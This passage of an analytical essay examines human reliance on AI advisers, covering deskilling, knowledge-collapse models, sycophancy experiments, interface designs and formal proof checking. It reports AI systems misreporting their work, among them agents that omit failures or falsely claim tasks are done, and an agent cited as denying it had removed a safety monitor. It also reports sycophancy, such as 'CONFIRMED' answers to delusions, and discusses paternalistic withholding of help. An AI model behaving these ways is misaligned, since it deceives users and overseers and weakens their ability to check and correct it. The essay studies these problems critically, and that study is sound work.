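As an AI makes fewer errors, losing the ability to check it does proportionally less harm, as long as the remaining errors are no more dangerous than the old ones. Suppose a doctor used to catch half of an AI's errors but, after years of relying on it, catches only a fifth. If the AI is wrong about 15 patients in 100, the doctor misses an extra 4.5 errors per 100 patients. That number falls to 0.9 if the AI is wrong about three patients in 100, and to 0.03 if it is wrong about one in 1,000.

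Even a reliable AI stops working in a power cut. If every clinic in a city uses the same AI, an outage affects them all at once, and they can't lend each other staff. Even then, a second AI from another company or a printed protocol may be a better backup than a skill the doctors haven't used for two years.

Many checks no longer need a human because software, laboratory tests and other AIs can do them. People still have to choose the goal, supply unrecorded facts and check whose interests the AI serves. Another AI can help with that last check, but then someone has to decide whether to believe the second AI, and an owner who would tamper with the first might also tamper with the second. Guarding against that takes a limited number of skilled, independent people, but doesn't require everyone to be able to redo the AI's work.

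### Two perfect advisers

A hypothetical judge, Nora, has an AI adviser that is always available and never wrong, and she consults it about her health, her savings and her cases. The adviser makes no errors that could harm her, so anything she has lost by depending on it must be something other than accuracy. In *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2016) asks whether handing over the collection and processing of information is a problem for a person's ability to acquire true beliefs, and by that measure Nora's dependence is not a problem.

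Nora may have lost some understanding. She knows that an investment is safe but not why, unless she asks. Understanding is useful mainly because it helps people with the next case, and Nora will never face a case without the adviser. Understanding something still has value for its own sake, though that value may be small when the subject is savings accounts and large when it is her own children.

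Whether a person loses autonomy by relying on an AI adviser that is never wrong depends on what she asks it. If it tells her which account pays more interest, she still decides what to save for. If it also tells her what to save for, its advice is right only if it fits her own values. She may never have worked out what those are, and she could follow excellent advice all her life without doing so.

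Responsibility is harder, because other people are involved. Nora sends a man to prison on the adviser's recommendation, and the sentence is correct. When he asks why, she can repeat the adviser's reasons, but if he objects, she has to consult the adviser again. She has the authority to sentence him but cannot answer for how she uses it. Some people would say the man has been wronged, while others would prefer a correct sentence from Nora to a mistaken one from a judge who could explain it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about citizens, who need to be able to form and revise their own beliefs to take an informed part in democracy.

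Now suppose the adviser has the same perfect record, but its owner can change how it works overnight. Nora's decisions are just as good today, but tomorrow the owner could make the adviser give false answers. The owner could also keep every answer true but change which truths the adviser offers, so that it always names the owner's pension fund out of five equally good ones. Nora couldn't tell, and the adviser's long record gives her good reason not to check. Even if the owner never does this, her decisions stay good only as long as the owner allows it.

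Real AI advisers change over time. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic wants its AI to have, including concern for users' long-term flourishing, and they expect the document to change in important ways. The changes may be improvements, but users don't choose them.

Nora's own skill would give her some protection against the owner, as would a rival adviser, public notice of every change, or outside auditors. If she can switch advisers easily, she may depend on AI without being subject to any one owner. The loss of autonomy in this case comes mostly from one owner's control over an adviser she can't replace.

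### Whether the person would endorse it

Nora could answer that her dependence is her own business. On this view, dependence is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, for example by listing healthy food first on a menu. A nudge passes if the people it influences would judge themselves better off.

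The test works well for some kinds of dependence. An accountant who always hated adding columns by hand, for example, will be glad to have forgotten how. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, also discusses people who struggle with self-control. The chess students fit this description, since many kept pressing the button but would rather have trained without it. But Sunstein sees a difficulty when the nudge itself creates the preferences by which people later judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that after a life-changing choice people might be happy either way, in which case the test can't show which option is better.

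Years of using an AI could change a person in this way. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows with numbers how the test then fails. His examples are about becoming a parent, but the same numbers fit a songwriter who is deciding whether to let an AI write her melodies. They represent how much she values each way of working:

| | Writing alone | Writing with the AI |
|---|---|---|
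| Case A: now, and later if she writes alone | 12 | 8 |
| Case A: later, if she uses the AI | 4 | 128 |
| Case B: now, and later if she writes alone | 120 | 128 |
| Case B: later, if she uses the AI | 8 | 12 |

In case A, a woman would rather write alone, but if she used the AI she would come to love it. If she were asked only afterwards, she would endorse her dependence, but only because using the AI had changed her values. Asking her beforehand as well avoids this problem, because she would reject the dependence then. In case B, however, she would endorse it both times, and she would end up with a life she values at 12 when she could have had one she values at 120.

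Pettigrew's remedy is to combine the values of a person's present and future selves. Suppose the songwriter gives her present self three times the weight of her future self. In case B, using the AI scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for writing alone, so she should write alone. In case A, using the AI scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than the 12 for writing alone, so she should use the AI.

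The result in case A is a problem for applying this remedy to AI. With these weights, the sum favours working with the AI if she will later value doing so at more than 24. A company could achieve that by making the AI write better melodies or by making it flatter her, and the sum would be the same either way. Pettigrew lets people give less weight to a future self they don't recognise, but the songwriter would have to foresee what she will become. It seems better to also ask how her values changed. If she learned that the AI had been flattering her, she would probably stop endorsing the arrangement, but she would not mind learning that it had trained her ear. It would also be fairer to ask her again after a few months without the AI than while she uses it every day.

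Her endorsement can't settle the matter for a group or for other people, such as the man Nora sent to prison.

### How sensible choices add up

Suppose three laboratories test whether a drug is safe, and each relies on an AI that is right 97% of the time. If they use different AIs with independent errors, all three will be wrong in about 3 of every 100,000 cases. If they use the same AI and it makes the same mistakes for each, all three will be wrong in 3 of every 100. Each laboratory is equally accurate either way, so none has a reason to change what it does.

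Ibrahim and colleagues warn of such shared failures where many hospitals or public agencies buy the same system. They suggest that several systems misreading the same news could cause a sudden crash in financial markets. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in a mathematical model, that replacing specialised local systems for pooling knowledge with a single global one worsens learning in at least one respect.

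Using AI can also narrow the range of ideas people produce. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less diverse ideas and more similar phrasing, even after the researchers took the model away. This can be a loss for the group even if each writer's work improved. For example, if 30 towns ask the same AI how to reduce traffic and all adopt its good first suggestion, nobody finds out whether a more unusual plan would have worked better. Personalised AI might make people's ideas less alike, but *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that it could do this by keeping each user away from unfamiliar views.

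### When people stop producing knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens when everyone makes the reasonable choice to let AI solve their problems. For example, a programmer who spends a day tracking down a rare fault learns how to fix her own program. She may also learn something general, and if she posts it online, thousands of others benefit. If an AI fixes the fault in a minute, she saves a day, but she has nothing to post that others could learn from.

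People in the model need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own situation, such as one patient's symptoms. Effort produces both, but people put in effort only for the sake of their own situation. The AI supplies knowledge of the situation directly, so they make less effort. The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next like this:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λIe) + Σ²

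Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who share what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. Suppose X is 5, λIe is 5 and Σ² is 0.1. The right-hand side is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so X stays at 5. If effort halves, X falls to about 4.3 in the next period, and would settle at about 3.9 if effort stayed there. But people then try even less, because knowing one's own situation is less useful to someone with less general knowledge, and X falls further.

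How far general knowledge falls depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 34%. Above 4, a sufficiently accurate AI makes general knowledge disappear. Below 4, some always survives, but the more accurate the AI, the less there is. In both cases, under a technical condition, improving the AI beyond a certain level of accuracy makes people worse off in the long run.

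Several assumptions drive these results:

| Assumption | Effect in the model | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing one's situation is worthless without general knowledge | Even perfect advice becomes useless | An AI that recommends a treatment can supply both kinds of knowledge |
| The AI produces no general knowledge | Only human effort can maintain the stock | AI has predicted protein structures and proved theorems |
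| People gain nothing from adding to shared knowledge | They ignore the benefit to others | Some programmers share solutions for reputation or pleasure |
| Effort responds very strongly to its reward | General knowledge can disappear altogether | Kallel and El Louadi note that licences and legal liability keep doctors learning |
| Everyone in a generation is alike | Everyone cuts their effort together | Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations or differing preferences |

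Acemoglu and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. When AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. Kallel and El Louadi reply that the AI's contribution may grow with its accuracy, in which case better AI could increase the stock. They consider the assumption that AI adds nothing the model's weakest point, and they are probably right, especially in fields where software can check the results.

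Acemoglu and colleagues consider making AI advice deliberately less accurate, which companies have little reason to do. Their other remedy is to help people share what they learn, which always makes people better off in their model.

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research finding that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may now do so in private chats that researchers can't see. The model also implies that AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people stop contributing. So far, though, coding AI has improved greatly while Stack Overflow has declined. If that continues for many more years,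 it will be strong evidence against the model.

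## How the AI's own behaviour affects trust

An AI that flatters a songwriter may gain her trust without writing better melodies. Language models may also sound certain, seem human, give complete answers or leave out what went wrong. These habits can change how much people trust a model without changing how often it is right. Someone who judges an AI by them can trust it too much or too little, even after paying close attention.

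### Sycophancy

It is fairly easy to test whether an AI agrees with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied a less obvious form of sycophancy, in which the AI endorses what the user has done. It can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the AI may reply that they did what was right for them. There is no correct answer to check such advice against, so the user is unlikely to find out that it was flattery.

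Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on every post blamed the poster, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. This result overstates the difference between models and people, because the researchers chose only posts where the human verdict went against the poster, and a second group of readers would probably have sided with some of the posters too. The tests ended in August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

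To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. In a similar experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single response. The table shows how average ratings differed between people who got the agreeing AI and people who got the disagreeing one:

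| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

In the live conversations, one version of the AI approved of everything and the other condemned it. Without a neutral version, the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. The agreeing AI may also have been right about some of the conflicts. But people thought it was more competent even though both versions ran on the same model, and they were about equally likely to describe either version in terms such as "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues point out that a person who mistakes flattery for an independent opinion may be worse off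 than if they had never asked for advice.

### How sure an answer sounds

People can't check every answer, so they need some sign of which ones to check. Suppose the doctor in the running example has time to check 20 of the AI's 100 answers. The AI is right about 76 of the 80 patients with clear symptoms but only 9 of the 20 with unclear ones, which makes 85 in all. If the AI words its answers about the 20 unclear cases as uncertain, the doctor can check those and find 11 errors. If all 100 answers sound alike, the AI is just as accurate, but the doctor who checks 20 at random will find only about three errors.

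An AI that hedged every answer would be no more useful than one that never hedged, because the doctor still couldn't tell which answers to check. She might also reject more of its right answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people relied less on language models when uncertainty was conveyed. That is an improvement only if the models express doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems.

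Language models also imitate experts in ways that don't depend on words like "certainly". Ibrahim and colleagues mention citations and neatly structured responses, which can make an answer seem more authoritative. False precision is another example, since a figure like 70% looks calculated even if it wasn't. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that the AI sometimes gave exact answers about things nobody could know. Some users who asked for help with romantic messages received probabilities of success and instructions to wait three to four hours before replying.

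### Warmth and human-like manner

When an AI asks follow-up questions and expresses sympathy, people may expect other human qualities from it, such as goodwill or a memory of what they said last week. Chen and colleagues showed people five-minute videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video rated language models higher on mental capacities such as having intentions and remembering things. The result held in a second experiment with 604 people, where the machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

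The videos changed how people thought about AI but not the AI's own manner, so this is indirect evidence about warmth. Cheng and colleagues tested manner more directly in an experiment with imagined disputes. Some people read a response in the tone of a close friend, and others read the same content in a more machine-like style. The tone did not affect how right people thought they had been in the dispute.

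The published figures, read in the usual way, imply that a friendly tone raised participants' moral trust (how moral they thought the AI was) in the disagreeing AI by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7. With that tone, the agreeing AI no longer had an advantage in moral trust. Warmth may therefore make honest criticism easier to accept, and a company that removed it might make flattery more attractive. The effects were modest, though, and a friendly tone doesn't show that the advice is good.

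### Complete answers where a hint would do

A complete answer can hide an AI's mistakes, because the user doesn't do the steps that would expose them. Suppose a student has to work out (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. If the AI gives a wrong final answer, the student may copy it. If it instead gives a bad hint, such as converting the first two fractions to sixths, the student will find that 7/8 isn't a whole number of sixths and may begin to doubt the AI.

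Complete answers can also leave people less able to judge the next one. In the repeated fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had mainly asked for answers later did worse alone than those who had asked for hints, though participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. A person who can no longer do the problems can judge an answer only by the AI's manner. Still, unlike flattery, a complete answer is often what the user needs, because a hint is a nuisance to someone who just wants the result.

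### Failures that go unreported

An agent that works alone for hours may run into a missing file or a server it can't reach and not mention this in its final note. An agent can also deny what it has done. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that did this after removing a safety monitor.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Both finish 80 and run into an obstacle in the other 20, but they differ in how often they report it:

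| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 80 | 80 |
| Obstacles reported | 18 | 5 |
| Notes that the task is done | 82 | 95 |
| Share of those notes that are true | 98% | 84% |

An agent looks more reliable when it reports fewer of its failures. A programmer who reads only the notes will conclude that agent A succeeds 82% of the time and agent B 95%. The programmer will probably trust B more and check its work less, although 15 of B's notes are false and only two of A's are.

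Experience may not correct this impression. To judge how far to trust an AI, a person needs to know when it succeeded and when it failed, and B's notes give a false record of this. Some of B's failures will emerge later, for example when customers can't pay, but by then other people may have changed the code, and people may not connect the fault with B. Reading the notes more carefully won't help, so the programmer has to look at the work itself.

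### What immediate approval rewards

Developers have trained chatbots partly on people's reactions to the chatbots' responses. In the common method that Sharma and colleagues describe, people say which responses they prefer, and a preference model learns to predict this. The chatbot then learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

This process can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Suppose people prefer the more flattering of two responses in 55 out of 100 comparisons. The preference model learns to score flattery slightly higher, and a chatbot trained only to maximise that score would flatter people nearly every time. In practice, developers also train for other qualities, such as accuracy, and now often use examples generated from written principles.

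There is good evidence that people's immediate reactions favour some of these behaviours. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the agreeing AI's responses as better. Sharma and colleagues found that users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes preferred the response that carried more of this risk.

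These results don't show how much of any chatbot's sycophancy comes from training on approval ratings. Measuring that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without those ratings. People who click thumbs-up may also differ from those who never do. But the ratings are a poor safeguard, because someone who has just been flattered or falsely told that a task is done doesn't yet have a reason to complain. Developers could ask people to rate the advice again a month later, when they know how it turned out. Cheng and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, since it brings users back.

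### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can show that an AI's behaviour affects people, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless it leads to one of these, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

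The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

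Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages the AI wrote and later felt that "it wasn't me".

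About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. When users' beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was the AI agreeing with what the user already thought, followed by false precision. Invented facts were less common. In some conversations, Claude responded "CONFIRMED" to a user who believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them.

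The exact rates are uncertain. The researchers report that more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Because severe cases are so rare, small errors could also change the rates a lot. If Opus wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the highest rate reported. The rates could also be too low, because the filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to mention it.

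The differences between subjects are large, which makes them more reliable than the rates themselves. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. The models may have changed, or different people may have started giving feedback.

### What developers say they want

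Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave, and neither wants a model that seeks immediate approval. Askell and colleagues accept reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, though the songwriter's case showed that this test is imperfect. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about their having other support too.

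According to Claude's constitution, people may depend on an AI as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, without being able to verify what it tells them, so long as their trust responds to how reliable it is. The constitution also includes a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should also avoid even white lies, and if it can't find a real solution that makes a program pass its tests, it should tell the user rather than rig the code to pass them.

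OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version rests on five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Constantin, models should also not tell people what they seem to want to hear, though models may take a side when asked.

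In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI moved a rule about controlling and communicating the side effects of a model's actions to a level at which users can override it, although an AI he consulted thought the change would make no practical difference.

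Both documents describe intended behaviour. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always behave as they intend, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied show how far a model's behaviour can depart from such aims.

### Telling welcome reliance from unwelcome

A model has to infer from the conversation which kind of reliance is involved. It can consider what the person has said they want, whether they will soon have to manage alone, and whether they are handing over a chore or a decision about their own life.

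Suppose Marta, who runs a bakery, pastes in her sales figures and asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds them up by month. She hasn't said she wants to learn about spreadsheets, so the model should give her the formula, perhaps with a quick way to check the total. Marta then mentions that she has a bookkeeping exam on Friday and will have to write such formulas herself. Because of the exam, the model could suggest that she try the next formula first and offer to look at her attempt. If she replies that she'll study tomorrow and needs the figures tonight, it should give her the formula.

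Daniel has quarrelled with his sister and asks the model to draft a text to her. One draft is ordinary help. But he then pastes in her reply and asks what to write back, and continues until he has sent seven drafts unchanged. His sister is now in effect arguing with the model. Before drafting an eighth message, the model could ask Daniel what he most wants her to understand. If he answers that he was frightened, not angry, the next draft can express what he actually felt. If he asks whether his sister is a narcissist, the model should explain that it has heard only one side and can't tell.

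The model could misread either person. Daniel may find writing so hard that he would gladly endorse this arrangement, and the model may not be able to tell that from a single conversation. Asking him once is better than silently deciding for him, and if he explains why he wants the drafts, the model should believe him. It shouldn't ask every time, though. Askell and colleagues count needless questions and unrequested moralising among the ways a model can fail people.

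### When withholding help becomes paternalistic

A model that refused to give Marta a formula until she had tried to write it would be treating her like a child. She may have a good reason she hasn't mentioned, and how she spends her time is up to her. Liu and colleagues compare a good AI to a mentor who sometimes declines to help, but a student usually chooses a mentor in order to learn, and the mentor gets to know the student, while a chatbot may have access to only the last three messages.

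In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's revised Model Spec warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. Its example is a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them be foolish.

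Secretly giving worse help would be the most harmful form of paternalism, because it is also a failure that the model doesn't report. If the model gave Marta a deliberately vague answer to make her think, she might conclude that it was bad at spreadsheets and stop using it for work it does well. Askell and colleagues rule this out. They allow Claude to decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but require it to be open about not helping fully.

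An AI can also overcorrect for flattery. The disagreeing AI in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment treated people's behaviour as morally unacceptable, but Sharma and colleagues see a risk of disempowerment when an AI becomes the judge of right and wrong. The model could instead describe how Daniel's message might look to his sister, which would give him something new to consider and let him reach his own verdict. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeing AI was less likely to bring up the other person's point of view. If Daniel also asks for the model's opinion, it can give one and remind him that it hasn't heard from his sister.

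## Procedures and interfaces meant to keep reliance appropriate

Few users can change how a model behaves, but they and their employers can decide when people see its answer, what appears beside it, and what people must do before accepting it. If one of these measures makes people suspicious of everything the AI produces, they accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a test has to count both to avoid overstating the measure's benefit.

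### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before acting on a first impression. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI named the right ingredient for three meals out of four. In the ordinary version, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing versions, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

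When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary version and 48% of the time with forcing. With forcing, they also picked the right ingredient more often on these meals (27% of the time instead of 8%), though people with no AI did so 49% of the time. Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% instead of 56%). It must therefore have made people less accurate when the AI was right, and these averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. The three forcing versions did about equally well, and people found them more complex than the ordinary one.

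Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people sometimes had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. They relied on the AI more when they didn't have to write first, perhaps to make up for the extra effort when they did. The researchers suggest using forcing measures only when the AI isn't highly confident, but that works only if its confidence reliably indicates when it is wrong.

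*Thinking Twice* (2026) describes a gentler version, in which people can try a brain teaser themselves before getting ChatGPT's help or skip that step. This respects their choice, but the people most inclined to copy the answer may also be the most inclined to skip the attempt.

When a doctor answers first, the AI may pick up that answer, as seems to have happened in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The doctor can prevent this by writing the answer on paper.

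### What appears beside the answer

Two experiments used answers generated by GPT-4o to measure both kinds of error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered questions from a law school admission test, saw advice that was also wrong about half the time, and then answered again.

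| Task | What the AI showed | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer only | 78% | 33% |
| Factual questions | Answer and explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Factual questions | Answer and sources | 68% | 27% |
| Factual questions | Answer, explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |
| Law school test | Answer and explanation | 56% | 34% |
| Law school test | The same, with a warning to verify it | 44% | 29% |
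| Law school test | The same, with doubtful words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Law school test | Explanation that implied the answer without stating it | 37% | 42% |

The law school figures cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. One wrong explanation put Brazil's population at around 213 million and South America's at around 430 million, yet concluded that Brazil had more than two thirds of the total. People noticed some of these contradictions, but they still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

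Sources on their own reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, but adding an explanation removed most of that reduction. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who open sources may be more careful anyway. Opening a source isn't always enough. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians often gave up right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

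The highlighting marked words that the model had given a low probability. This is an imperfect sign of doubt, since a word can be improbable just because several others would have worked equally well. The highlighting reduced over-reliance but seems to have increased under-reliance, although the increase could be due to chance.

That exchange is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong often enough when it and the person disagree. In the running example, the AI is right in about 71 of every 100 disagreements. If the doctor responded to highlighting as these people did, she would avoid about five more of the AI's mistakes but reject about ten more of its right answers. The same highlighting would help her if the AI were right in fewer than about 56 of the 100. So as AI improves, measures that make people generally more suspicious of it become more likely to do harm.

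Displaying the AI's confidence as a percentage may not help much more. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, telling people how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure did no better than an explanation alone.

On the law school questions, only the plain warning significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance. But it was the same sentence every time, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing it. It also did not significantly improve the balance when the same people estimated how many objects were in a photograph. In that task, people who saw a calculation with the last step missing moved towards bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, but they ignored good advice 33% of the time instead of 9%.

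### When an explanation helps

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

Five studies tested this by asking 731 people which exit a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and, for some people, highlighted the path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares. Accuracy also rose in these mazes, so people hadn't simply become more suspicious. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze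 of that size.

The same path written out as "left, left, up, right", which people had to trace themselves, was no better than no explanation. Higher pay for right answers also reduced over-reliance, which fits the idea that people weigh effort against reward.

The mazes were unusually favourable because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that few real tasks are like this. An AI that judges whether a hotel review is fake can highlight the words that influenced it most, but a reader still can't tell from them whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't let people check the answer. In 21 of those 24, the person and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three, they did better, but they did just as well without the explanation. In the other five of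 the 29, the explanation did allow checking, and the person and AI together always did better than either alone.

Five cases are few, and Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were public. But their account explains why so many explanations fail, and designers can use it to ask whether a user could spot a wrong answer faster from the explanation than by doing the task alone. For example, a chatbot that answers a question about a contract can quote the clause it used, which the user can read in seconds. A paragraph on why the answer is plausible gives the user much less to check.

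### Proofs a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of checking that takes little effort. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Such an error can ruin a long proof, and a tired reader can easily miss it. But about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

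Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed logical rules, from axioms, definitions and results it has already checked. Who wrote the proof and how well it reads don't affect the result.

An accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, to formalize the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13, one can write that for every number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the writer leaves out "greater than n", the statement becomes trivially true, because p = 3 works for every n. The kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof of this statement, but the proof doesn't show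 that there are infinitely many pairs.

A statement in Lean can look familiar but mean something unexpected. For example, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The reader must also check that the proof doesn't rest on an extra axiom that assumes the difficult part, though Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

Having a computer check the proof can save a lot of time. Suppose an AI's proofs are right 97% of the time, and a mathematician would need 40 hours to check one by hand and would catch 80% of the errors. By the checking rule, this is worth doing only if a missed error would waste more than about 1,700 hours of work. If the mathematician instead spends an hour reading the formal statement, a computer checks the proof, and together they catch 95% of the errors, the threshold falls to about 35 hours.

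This also takes less skill than checking the whole proof, though sometimes not much less. In a new field, the statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. The kernel's rejection is also less informative than its acceptance, since a theorem can be true even if one attempt to prove it fails. Likewise, a highlighted path that hits a wall doesn't show that a maze has no way out.

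About 55% of the OpenAI papers had no proof code, so someone has to read them or translate them into Lean. Most other work has no formal version. Nobody can describe a patient's illness precisely enough for a computer to prove the diagnosis, although some parts of medical work can be checked exactly, such as calculating a dose from a patient's weight.

### Limits on help and interfaces that object

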